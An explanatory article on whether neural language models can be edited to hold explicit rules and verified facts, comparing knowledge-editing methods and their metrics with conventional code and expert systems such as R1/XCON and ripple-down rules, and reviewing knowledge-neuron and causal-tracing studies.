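# Whether neural language models can be edited to encode explicit rules and verified facts

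## How a language model works and what editing it would require

A neural language model is a computer system that calculates how probable each possible next word is in a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model's behavior comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process sets using very large amounts of text. Model editing, also known as knowledge editing, means changing a trained model's answers on one chosen matter without retraining the whole model. This is useful when a town elects a new mayor, a legislature changes a tax threshold, or someone finds an error, because the model otherwise keeps giving the old answer.

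In ordinary software, a developer who finds such an error corrects it in the source code. Developers of a language model cannot do this because they do not know which of its billions of numbers to change, as Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student working on editing methods, explained in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023). The question is whether someone can still put an explicit rule, or a fact that a person has verified against an outside source, into a neural network and get the same result as a programmer who corrects source code. That depends on how the network produces an answer.

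### From text to a probability for the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words are one token, but words in other languages often break into several. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German sentence. In another of the textbook's examples, a model given the phrase "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A separate step then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The system appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the result. If the token is "all", the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77.

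A language model answers a question by repeatedly predicting what comes next in the text. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" and a marker for the answer, a well-trained model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is in the text, "Darwin" follows. The model does not consult a list of authors in a separate step.

Nearly all current language models compute these probabilities with a transformer, a type of neural network that consists of a stack of similar layers. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the token's meaning. In the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Every layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), and each part adds something to the vector it receives:

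$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$. Each layer only adds to this vector, so an early layer's contribution remains in the sum that later layers receive, unless one of them cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer multiplies each position's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For each position, it compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the results into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. In "The mayor of Northtown is", attention can bring information about "mayor" and "Northtown" (an invented town) to the position of "is". The model computes the next token from this last position, the only one that can receive information from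 the whole text.

The MLP layer works on each position separately. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a tool for exploring editing methods, write it as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}} \, f(W_{\text{up}}^{\top} x)$$

The first matrix compares the incoming vector $x$ with thousands of patterns. The function $f$ suppresses weak matches, and the second matrix adds a vector for every pattern that matched. Many researchers therefore read the MLP as a store of keys and values, in which a key that matches "mayor of Northtown" would add a value that favors "Omar". Most methods for editing weights build on this reading. It is harder to establish whether models really store facts in such pairs, partly because of superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. The matrices are also large. If the vectors have 4,096 numbers and the middle stage is four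 times as wide, which is a common ratio, each matrix holds about 67 million weights.

After the last layer a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there were only three tokens, with scores 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Raising the second score from 3 to 6 would make the second token the most likely, with a probability of about 0.73. An edit that changes the answer to a single question therefore only has to raise the new answer's score above the old one's. It is harder to do this for every relevant question and no others.

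The weights are the numbers in the matrices, and they stay fixed after training unless someone changes them. The activations are the vectors the network computes for a particular input. A question about Northtown and a question about Paris run through the same weights but produce different activations. A change to the activations lasts for one input, while the network uses a changed weight on every later input, including inputs that nobody anticipated.

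### How training sets the weights

Training, rather than a programmer, sets a language model's weights. It starts with a network that predicts badly and feeds it running text, token by token. At each position, the training program takes the probability $p$ that the network gave to the actual next token and computes a penalty, $-\log p$. With the natural logarithm, the penalty is 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The program then calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the penalty and how strongly it would do so. It adjusts the weights accordingly and continues through the text. Jurafsky and Martin report that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

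The model learns everything it can do this way. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences whose last word a model learns to predict. It learns a fact about Virginia Woolf from "The author of A Room of One's Own is" and arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is". It learns a prejudice from "The professor said that" if "he" follows often enough. All three examples adjust the same weights, and nothing in the procedure labels one as a fact, another as a rule and the third as a prejudice. Later stages of training, in which developers use examples to make the model follow instructions, decline harmful requests and reason in steps, also adjust the weights.

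Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that people do not program language models directly, and that the models learn strategies in training that their developers cannot readily understand. A programmer who wants to change a line of code knows that somebody wrote it for a purpose, whereas nobody wrote a model's individual weights or stated what each one is for.

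Mitchell described two ways the same procedure can fail when used to teach the model one new fact. If the program changes the model too little, the model gives the new prime minister's name only after one exact wording of the question. If the program changes it too much, the model gives that name when someone asks about the prime minister of India.

### Facts, rules and edits

Most research on editing deals with fact triples, which have a subject, a relation and an object, for instance (Northtown, mayor, Omar Reyes). An edit replaces the object. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, writes an edit as $e = (s, r, o \to o^*)$, where $o$ is the old object and $o^*$ the new one.

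A rule is a general statement that covers many cases, such as "the mayor chairs the council". It applies to Northtown and to towns that nobody has listed, but it must be combined with facts to give an answer about a particular person. A rule can also be expressed in several forms. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) records each rule as a formula, a description in words and a worked example. One of its test edits deliberately changes the geometric mean of two numbers from $\sqrt{a \times b}$ to $\sqrt{a + b}$. A model that has learned the edited rule should write the new formula, describe it as the square root of the sum, and use it to give 5 for the numbers 16 and 9, where the true rule gives 12.

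Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, state what an edit ought to do with an equation in two cases. Let $f$ be the model before the edit and $f'$ the model after it, and let the edit attach the new answer $y_e$ to the prompt $x_e$. Then

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope} \\ f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope} \end{cases}$$

The scope contains the prompt itself and its equivalents, such as "Who is Northtown's mayor?" and "Who runs the town hall in Northtown?". The equation is an ideal, and it doesn't cover other questions whose answers depend on the edited fact. The answer to "Which party does the mayor of Northtown belong to?" may have to change with the election, but the new answer is the name of a party, not Omar Reyes, so the question fits neither case. Yao and colleagues introduced a separate measure for such consequences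 of an edit.

### Four places to make a change

A person who wants a different answer can intervene at four points between the question and the output.

The most direct place to edit a model is its weights. Some methods look for the weights responsible for a fact and recalculate them, while others train a second network to generate the changes. A variant keeps the existing weights and adds a few new ones. A change to the weights applies to every later input and requires no extra components when the model runs.

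Another method is to change the text given to the model. If the sentence "The mayor of Northtown is Omar Reyes" comes before the question, attention can carry the name to the position where the answer begins. This changes only the activations, not the weights, so the effect ends when the sentence is no longer in the input.

An external store makes that practical for many facts. The store may be a database, a collection of documents or a list of corrections. In a step called retrieval, a search program finds material relevant to the question and gives it to the model. Mitchell compared such a store to a notebook of corrections that a student keeps in a back pocket. SERAC, a method he helped develop, uses a classifier to predict whether a stored correction applies to a new question. If one does, a second model answers using the correction; otherwise the original model answers.

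The last point is the step that picks the next token. The model supplies probabilities and ordinary program code selects the token, so that code can also exclude tokens. At each step of constrained decoding, it excludes every token that would break a formal rule. If a form field must hold a date in figures, the code allows only digits and hyphens in the right order, whatever the model's probabilities are.

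*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods somewhat differently, into four types: locating and then editing weights, training an editor network, adding parameters, and using external memory. The first three change existing weights or add new ones. Constrained decoding is not included because it leaves the stored facts untouched.

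### How researchers measure an edit

Yao and colleagues give formulas for the four measures that have become standard. In the slightly simplified versions below, $f(x)$ is the model's most probable answer to $x$ before the edit, and $f'(x)$ is its most probable answer afterwards. $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set of test questions.

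| Measure | Formula | In plain words | Question about Northtown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \text{edits}} \, \mathbb{1}\{f'(x) = y\}$ | The share of edited prompts to which the model gives the new answer. | "The mayor of Northtown is" |
| Generalization | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \text{rephrasings}} \, \mathbb{1}\{f'(x) = y\}$ | The share of rephrased prompts to which the model gives the new answer. | "Who is Northtown's mayor?" |
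| Locality | $\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{unrelated}} \, \mathbb{1}\{f'(x) = f(x)\}$ | The share of unrelated questions to which the model gives the same answer as before. | "On which river does Northtown lie?" |
| Portability | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \text{dependent}} \, \mathbb{1}\{f'(x) = y\}$ | The share of questions depending on the edited item to which the model gives the answer that now follows. | "Which party does Northtown's mayor belong to?" |

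If a tester edits 100 facts and the model then gives 97 of the new answers, reliability is 0.97. Some papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity", while Benz and colleagues use "locality" to mean that the edit touches only a small part of the weights. Papers also count correct answers differently. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) scores an answer token by token, so three correct tokens out of four score 0.75, where a stricter count would give 0.

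Generalization covers only other wordings of the same question, so a model could score perfectly on it without having acquired any general rule. Locality compares the model's answers with those it gave before the edit, not with the truth, as *SAKE* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound, states explicitly. A model that placed Northtown on the wrong river before the edit must still place it there afterward to get full marks.

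Yao and colleagues test portability by replacing the subject with an alias, asking the question in reverse (which town is Omar Reyes the mayor of?), and asking questions that need one further step. In one of their cases, the edit changes where Watts Humphrey studied from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, so the model should then say he studied in Ann Arbor instead of Dublin. They first checked that the model could supply the second fact, here the location of the university, and dropped the cases where it could not, so that a failure would point to the edit and not to a gap in what the model had learned.

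Somebody still has to decide which questions depend on an edit and which are unrelated to it, and that decision rests on the facts of the case, not a formula. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister. The name of the prime minister's spouse should change with it (portability), and the chancellor should remain Jeremy Hunt (locality). But prime ministers appoint chancellors, so if Sunak had replaced Hunt on taking office, the second question would have needed a new answer as well.

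Researchers usually test one edit at a time, scoring the model and then undoing the edit before making the next. In sequential editing, they leave each edit in place as they add more, which anyone maintaining a model in use would have to do.

### Five conditions for editing a model like a program

A programmer who changes one line counts on several things at once, mostly without thinking about them. For a language model they have to be spelled out as conditions:

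1. The item can be found. Before changing anything, the editor can point to the part of the system that produces the answer about Northtown's mayor. None of the four measures bears on this directly, since they look only at answers.
2. It can be changed alone. The mayor changes, while the river, the neighboring towns and the model's arithmetic stay as they were. Locality samples this.
3. Its consequences follow. If the mayor chairs the council, Omar Reyes appears as its chair without a second edit. Portability samples this.
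4. It can be stated in general form. The editor enters "the mayor chairs the council" once, and the model applies it to every town, including towns absent from the examples used to make the edit.
5. The result can be checked. Someone can establish afterwards that the change is in place and that nothing else has moved. The four measures supply averages over questions that a tester thought of asking, and the condition asks for more than that.

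A method can meet some of these conditions and fail others, and which ones it meets may depend on which of the four places it changes. The sections below therefore cover each condition separately. They begin with the standard of comparison, which is the source code of conventional software and the inference engines that apply written rules in expert systems.

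## What an edit achieves in conventional software and in rule-based systems

An expert system is a program that applies written rules to facts to give the kind of advice a specialist would. In the 1980s, companies and hospitals used such systems for tasks such as checking computer orders and commenting on blood tests. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe a design in which experts put their knowledge into words and engineers store it explicitly in a knowledge base. The knowledge base determines most of the system's interesting behavior, though some is still programmed directly. Someone can often change the system's behavior by editing one entry in the knowledge base, without changing the program.

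### One changed fact in a small knowledge base

Suppose a knowledge base about Northtown has two entries, "the mayor of Northtown is Lena Ortiz" and "the mayor chairs the council". The fact is the triple (Northtown, mayor, Lena Ortiz). The other entry is a production rule, which pairs a condition with an action:

IF (*t*, mayor, *x*) THEN add (*t*, council chair, *x*)

Here *t* stands for any town and *x* for any person. A separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts. In forward chaining the engine starts from the facts and works toward conclusions by repeating a short cycle:

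1. It compares the condition of every rule with the facts in working memory, a temporary store. The rule above matches when *t* is Northtown and *x* is Lena Ortiz.
2. It chooses one of the rules that match. Northtown has only one rule so far.
3. It carries out the rule's action, which adds (Northtown, council chair, Lena Ortiz) to working memory.

The engine stops when no rule can add anything new. After the election, an editor replaces Lena Ortiz with Omar Reyes in the fact about the mayor and runs the engine again from the two entries.

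| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fact the editor entered | (Northtown, mayor, Lena Ortiz) | (Northtown, mayor, Omar Reyes) |
| Rule | The mayor chairs the council. | The mayor chairs the council. |
| Fact the engine derived | (Northtown, council chair, Lena Ortiz) | (Northtown, council chair, Omar Reyes) |

The council has a new chair without a second edit, because nobody had entered the chair's name. The same rule applies to other towns, so if the editor adds (Southtown, mayor, Ida Berg), the engine infers that Ida Berg chairs Southtown's council.

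Finding the right entry is easy too. Richards (2009) recalls in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that expert systems could show a user the rule behind a conclusion and a trace of the rules that led to it. The trace for the question of who chairs Northtown's council consists of one rule and one fact, so if the answer is wrong, the error is in one of them.

### Withdrawing conclusions that have lost their reasons

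The edit left no outdated conclusions because the engine started afresh. Many systems run for a long time and keep their earlier conclusions in working memory. If the editor replaces the mayor in such a system, the engine adds Omar Reyes as chair of the council but keeps the old conclusion about Lena Ortiz, so the system now records two chairs. Deleting and rederiving every conclusion would fix this, but it would repeat many derivations that the edit did not affect.

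Jon Doyle dealt with the problem in a master's thesis at MIT in 1978. As McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, relates, Doyle described an independent module, a truth maintenance system, that looks after the beliefs of a problem-solving program. For each conclusion the module records a justification, meaning the entries from which the engine derived it. A conclusion stays in force only as long as at least one of its justifications holds. With one more rule, the records for Northtown look like this:

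| No. | Entry | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mayor of Northtown is Lena Ortiz. | The editor entered it. |
| 2 | The mayor chairs the council. | The editor entered it. |
| 3 | The chair of the council signs the budget. | The editor entered it. |
| 4 | Lena Ortiz chairs Northtown's council. | 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Lena Ortiz signs Northtown's budget. | 3 and 4 |

When the editor withdraws entry 1, entry 4 loses its only justification, so the module withdraws it and then entry 5, which depended on it. The two rules stay. When the editor enters Omar Reyes as mayor, the engine derives that he chairs the council and signs the budget, and the module records the new justifications.

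A conclusion can also have more than one justification. Suppose the knowledge base contains the conclusion that Lena Ortiz has a key to the town hall, which follows separately from her being mayor and from her being on the council. If she stops being mayor but stays on the council, the conclusion still holds. An editor who replaced her name with Omar Reyes's throughout the knowledge base would wrongly remove it.

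The module helps less when an editor adds the new mayor but forgets to withdraw the old one. The engine then derives two chairs, which is a contradiction only if someone has also written a rule that a town has one mayor. If so, the module can trace the contradiction to the two entries about the mayor. It cannot determine who won the election, so a person must choose which entry to drop. Theories of rational belief revision propose principles for this kind of choice.

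### What the programming language guarantees

Conventional programs usually keep their facts and rules in the code, in lines such as `tax_free_threshold = 12000`, rather than in a separate knowledge base. The programming language defines this line to mean that the name stands for 12,000 until another line changes it. A programmer who changes the number to 13,000 can search for every line that uses the name, and each will use the new value. If the tax rate is 20 percent, a person with an income of 12,500 owed 100 before the edit and owes nothing after it. The programmer can work this out by reading the code, without running it.

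Programmers also keep old versions of their code. A standard tool lists the lines that differ between two versions, so a colleague can see that only the threshold has changed. Reverting the change restores the old behavior, as long as the data and the surrounding software have not changed. Anyone who keeps a copy of a neural network's weights can also revert to it, but comparing two versions would show only numbers with no stated meaning.

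To decide whether the new behavior is correct, programmers need a specification, a statement of what the program ought to do that is independent of the code. A test checks whether the program gives the specified output for one input, such as a tax of 0 for an income of 12,500. A proof covers every input. For the knowledge base, the specification might require that every town with exactly one mayor has exactly one council chair. If "the mayor chairs the council" is the only entry that can produce a chair, it produces one for each mayor, so the requirement holds for every town, including any added later. The proof would still be valid if a town's charter gave the chair to someone else, because it shows only that the rules meet the specification. A person has to read the charter to check that the specification matches it.

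Even so, a change that looks correct can break something elsewhere, which programmers call a regression. Suppose Northtown's software stores names in the form "Omar Reyes", and a programmer changes this to "Reyes, Omar" so that a list of officials sorts by surname. The list is now right, but another part of the program, which prints invitations, treats the first word of the name as the given name and begins its letters with "Dear Reyes". The changed line does what the language definition prescribes, but the programmer overlooked a distant line that relied on the old format. The error would show up in a test of the invitations but not in a test of the list.

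So even in conventional software, a line can be changed alone only in the sense that the rest of the text stays the same. How far the effects spread depends on what else relies on that line. In a small program, a careful reader can trace those dependencies.

### Thousands of rules in R1/XCON

Production rules make these dependencies harder to see, because no rule refers to another by name. They affect one another through working memory and through the engine's choice among matching rules. Suppose an editor adds a rule for Northtown, "if the mayor is ill, the deputy chairs the council". When Omar Reyes is ill, both rules about the chair match. Depending on its design, the engine may select the more specific rule, the newer one or the one listed first. The rule "the mayor chairs the council" now has a different effect, although its wording is the same. When the deputy chairs the council, the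 deputy also signs the budget, because the rule about signing applies to whoever is in the chair, and the editor may not have thought of that.

*R1* (McDermott, 1981) describes a rule-based program of the same name that configured VAX-11 computers for their manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). R1 worked out from a customer's purchase order which parts had to be added or replaced to make the order complete and consistent. It then drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical computer fitted together. DEC's manufacturing organization used it regularly from January 1980.

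DEC first tried and failed to write a conventional program for the task, according to Middlesex University's lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. By 1986, R1/XCon had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent, and DEC estimated that it saved $25 million a year. If that accuracy held throughout, the system processed between 1,600 and 4,000 orders incorrectly.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the production version, XCON, had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years. About half of them changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. Wright (1993) gives a similar estimate from DEC, that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge changed each year, and says the most serious drawback to emerge once the system was in use was the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid.

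A computer manufacturer changes its products all the time, so XCON needed many edits. It accommodated them, and Soloway and colleagues call its performance satisfactory, but they report that each change was becoming more difficult to make. DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and writing XCON's successor in it. XCON's individual rules had been explicit and readable from the beginning, but that was not enough to keep thousands of them easy to edit.

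### GARVAN-ES1 and ripple-down rules

A much smaller medical system had the same problem. GARVAN-ES1 added clinical comments to the reports on patients' thyroid tests to help general practitioners decide what to do next. It was among the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, and its developers maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989, as Richards reports. It had about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and produced some 6,000 interpretations a year, according to Gaines and Compton in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*.

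Maintenance raised the accuracy of one of the first medical expert systems in clinical use, apparently GARVAN-ES1, from 96 to 99.7 percent in four years, as the person responsible for it recalls in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research*. At 6,000 reports a year, that would reduce the number of wrong reports from 240 to 18. But the knowledge base doubled in size over the same period, so the last few percentage points took about as much material as the first 96.

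Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, trace the difficulty to the way experts talk. An expert asked about a case justifies the decision rather than reporting how they reached it, and the justification depends on the context. A doctor may explain a diagnosis by pointing to one high hormone level, because the listeners already know the patient's other results. The same explanation is too broad as a rule for all patients. The knowledge engineer then adds conditions, which can change the outcome for patients the rule used to handle correctly. Gaines and Compton observe that rules look modular, but changing one has effects beyond that rule.

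Their remedy, ripple-down rules, has each correction apply only where the error occurred. The rules form a tree. Each rule can have an exception, which the engine tries if the rule matches, and an alternative, which it tries if the rule does not match. The last rule that matched supplies the conclusion. Gaines and Compton illustrate the procedure with a patient from the thyroid data:

1. The tree begins with a default conclusion of no thyroid disorder. For this patient, a rule that requires low values in two of the tests (T3 and FTI) matches and changes the conclusion to diagnosis 32. That rule has an exception for a high level of the hormone TSH, which also matches and gives diagnosis 11.
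2. The expert sees that the right answer is diagnosis 15.
3. The system retrieves the one earlier case that received diagnosis 11 through the same exception, and lists how the two patients differ. The record marks the new patient as sick and the earlier one as not sick.
4. The expert chooses this difference as the condition of a new exception: if the patient is sick, the diagnosis is 15.

The earlier patient keeps diagnosis 11. Patients who reach a conclusion through any other rule never reach the new exception, so their diagnoses cannot change. The tree's structure guarantees this, so the tree meets one of the five conditions, that an item can be changed alone, more fully than ordinary production rules do. The guarantee covers only which cases can change. A future patient who is sick and does have diagnosis 11 will now receive the wrong diagnosis until an expert notices and adds another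 exception.

When the developers rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, they needed about 550 simpler rules instead of 650, and they could add ten rules an hour instead of about two a day. Ripple-down rules can express exactly the same knowledge as production rules, so the gain came from the way their tree structure confines each edit.

A system built from small local corrections protects its old answers well, but it makes a general statement harder to enter just once. Richards shows this with a toy knowledge base that recognizes animals. It has five rules, one each for frog, toad, leopard, panther and tiger, and gives a single conclusion per case. Suppose the expert later wants it to name the type of animal as well, amphibian or mammal. In the strict form of the method, nobody changes or deletes an existing rule, so the expert must add an exception to each of the five and ends up with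 ten rules. A later version allows several conclusions per case. In that version, a single rule, that an animal which reproduces in water is an amphibian, covers both frogs and toads, and eight rules are enough.

GARVAN-ES1 also contributed a way of checking edits. Its maintainers stored every case that had forced a rule change, called these cornerstone cases, and reran them all after each change to see whether any conclusion had shifted. Programmers do the same when they rerun old tests after a patch. In ripple-down rules, the check is part of making the edit, because the expert cannot add a rule that would alter the conclusion for a stored case. Compton, Preston and colleagues caution in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that this is not total validation, because the stored cases protect earlier performance only as far as they represent it.

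### False, incomplete and missing rules

An inference engine draws conclusions from whatever its knowledge base contains. If Northtown's charter lets the councillors elect their own chair, the rule "the mayor chairs the council" is false, but the engine will still apply it to Omar Reyes without reporting an error. It will also draw conclusions from a mistyped name if the editor enters the new mayor's name incorrectly. Someone has to verify the entry outside the system, by comparing it with the election result.

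A rule can also be true of most cases but lack an exception, or the knowledge base may have nothing on a subject, as when Northtown's mayor resigns and nobody has entered a rule for a vacant office. The engine then derives no chair, which is at least easy to notice. It is worse when a rule matches and the rule that should have blocked it is missing. Compton and colleagues describe what they call the classic example, which they say may be apocryphal, in which an expert system concludes from laboratory results that a male patient is pregnant. Nobody had entered the fact that only women become pregnant, because no doctor would have needed to be told.

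Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, began the Cyc project in 1984 to supply this kind of knowledge. He and his colleagues set out to write down common sense as explicit statements in a formal language, in a single very large knowledge base. Compton and colleagues present the case for Cyc as being that specialized systems built on it could use its general knowledge where their own rules were insufficient. A system with access to the statement about women and pregnancy would not make the error with the male patient.

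Compton and colleagues doubt that common sense would be enough, because systems also make foolish errors within their own specialty. A system that interprets test results has to cope with a huge number of possible combinations, about 3.5 billion for just twenty measurements that can each be low, normal or high. No expert will be asked about all of these, most never occur in practice, and experts tend to speculate when they judge a combination they have never met. Testing before release can therefore establish that a system will make few errors, but not which errors it will make, when they will happen or how serious they will be.

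Their own proposal was a system that records, for every path through its rules, the values seen in earlier cases and issues a warning when a new case falls outside them. If every patient a rule had so far classified as pregnant was a woman, the first man classified that way would trigger a warning, even though the knowledge base contains nothing about men and pregnancy. In a first trial, researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical expert system by hand, and the system gave a warning for every error it made. It also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40 percent of cases, so the experts still had many cases to check.

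A larger study tested the warnings on chess endgames, tic-tac-toe positions and 21,822 thyroid cases, with a program standing in for the human expert. The warnings caught many errors and missed others. One weakness is that the method checks each value separately. If a rule has so far applied to old men and young women, a young man does not set off a warning, because the system has already seen both his age and his sex.

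## Whether a fact has a location in the weights

When an expert system names the wrong chair of Northtown's council, an editor can follow its trace to one rule and one fact. The first condition for editing a language model like a program is that an editor can likewise find the weights that make it name Lena Ortiz as mayor. Researchers have found parts of language models that strongly affect particular answers, but it is much less certain that those parts store the facts, or that finding them helps anyone change the facts.

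### MLP layers as a store of patterns

About two-thirds of a transformer's weights are in its MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested the idea that such a layer acts as a store of keys and values. Each neuron in the middle of the layer has one key and one value, and its activation is how strongly the key matches the incoming vector.

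Geva and colleagues examined what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer. They picked ten keys per layer at random and found the 25 training passages that best matched each one. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns in each key's passages and found at least one for every key. One key in the first layer matched text ending in "substitutes". A key in layer 13 matched text that ended partway through a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 matched text about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, while keys in the upper layers mostly responded to topics.

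These are patterns in text, and other results in the same study make it hard to read them as a list of facts. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. A typical input activates between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's keys, or roughly 400 to 2,000 at once. In at least 68 percent of cases, the highest-scoring word in the layer's output was not the highest-scoring word for any single value. Keys are also only loosely linked to their own values. In the upper layers, the value's highest-scoring word matched the next word of the passage that most strongly activated its key in at most about 3.5 percent of cases. That is far above chance (0.0004 percent), but it would give an editor little help in finding a single entry on Northtown's mayor.

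### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons behind particular facts. They used BERT, an older model that fills in a blank in a sentence, so the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin) becomes "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they raised the activation in small steps from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and added up how much each step changed the probability $P$ of the right answer:

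$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w} \, d\alpha$$

A neuron that contributes a lot to the right answer gets a high score. Dai and colleagues then compared several wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of them, which removed neurons that respond to one phrasing. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of nearly 37,000 in the model. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

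Setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Changing neurons chosen only for being highly active had hardly any effect. But a 29 percent fall would only lower a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, so much of the answer must come from elsewhere. The number of neurons per fact is also small partly because the researchers adjusted a threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five.

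Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to English grammar. They looked for the neurons that make BERT choose "those" rather than "that" before "horses". One neuron scored highly for both singular words, "this" and "that", and another for both plural words, "these" and "those". The search therefore locates grammatical number at least as neatly as it locates a fact such as the capital of Ireland. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights hold patterns of which tokens go together, and that calling these patterns knowledge is "at best, an oversimplification". A high score shows only that a neuron influences the choice of a word, and the editor still has to work out why. This holds even if, as a defender of the thesis could argue, a model may well keep grammar and facts in the same kind of store.

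### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took a different approach, which they call causal tracing. It looks for the point in the computation at which information about the subject becomes decisive. A program runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and answers "Seattle". The program records the vector at every token position and every layer.
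2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. This destroys much of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise but puts back one recorded vector, at one token position and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

Comparing the probability of the right answer across the runs gives two quantities:

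$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the answer's probability, and the indirect effect is how much restoring a single vector raises it again. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.4, that vector's indirect effect would be 0.399.

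Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half. Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer there, but the effect in the middle of the network was a new finding.

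They then tested the MLP and attention parts of each layer separately. At the last token of the subject, restoring only the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention contributions recovered 1.6. They also restored a vector in a low layer while holding the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values, and the restored vector lost its effect. Holding attention fixed in the same way did not have a comparable effect. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve properties of the subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

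Tracing works on activations, but an editor needs to know about weights. Meng and colleagues therefore used their own method, ROME, to change the weights of a single middle MLP layer, and the model gave the new answers. They took this as evidence that the layer stores the facts.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best in the layers where that fact has a strong tracing effect. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. They traced each fact and then used ROME to replace it with a false one, trying nine layers in turn.

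Tracing effect and editing success were not correlated as expected. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit, yet edits inside this range changed those facts too.

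One weakness of this evidence is that ROME succeeded in almost every layer, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Its average score was 99 percent in layer 6 and above 96 percent in every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other editing procedures and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 percent. The tests covered short English prompts and two models that are small by current standards, so larger models could behave differently.

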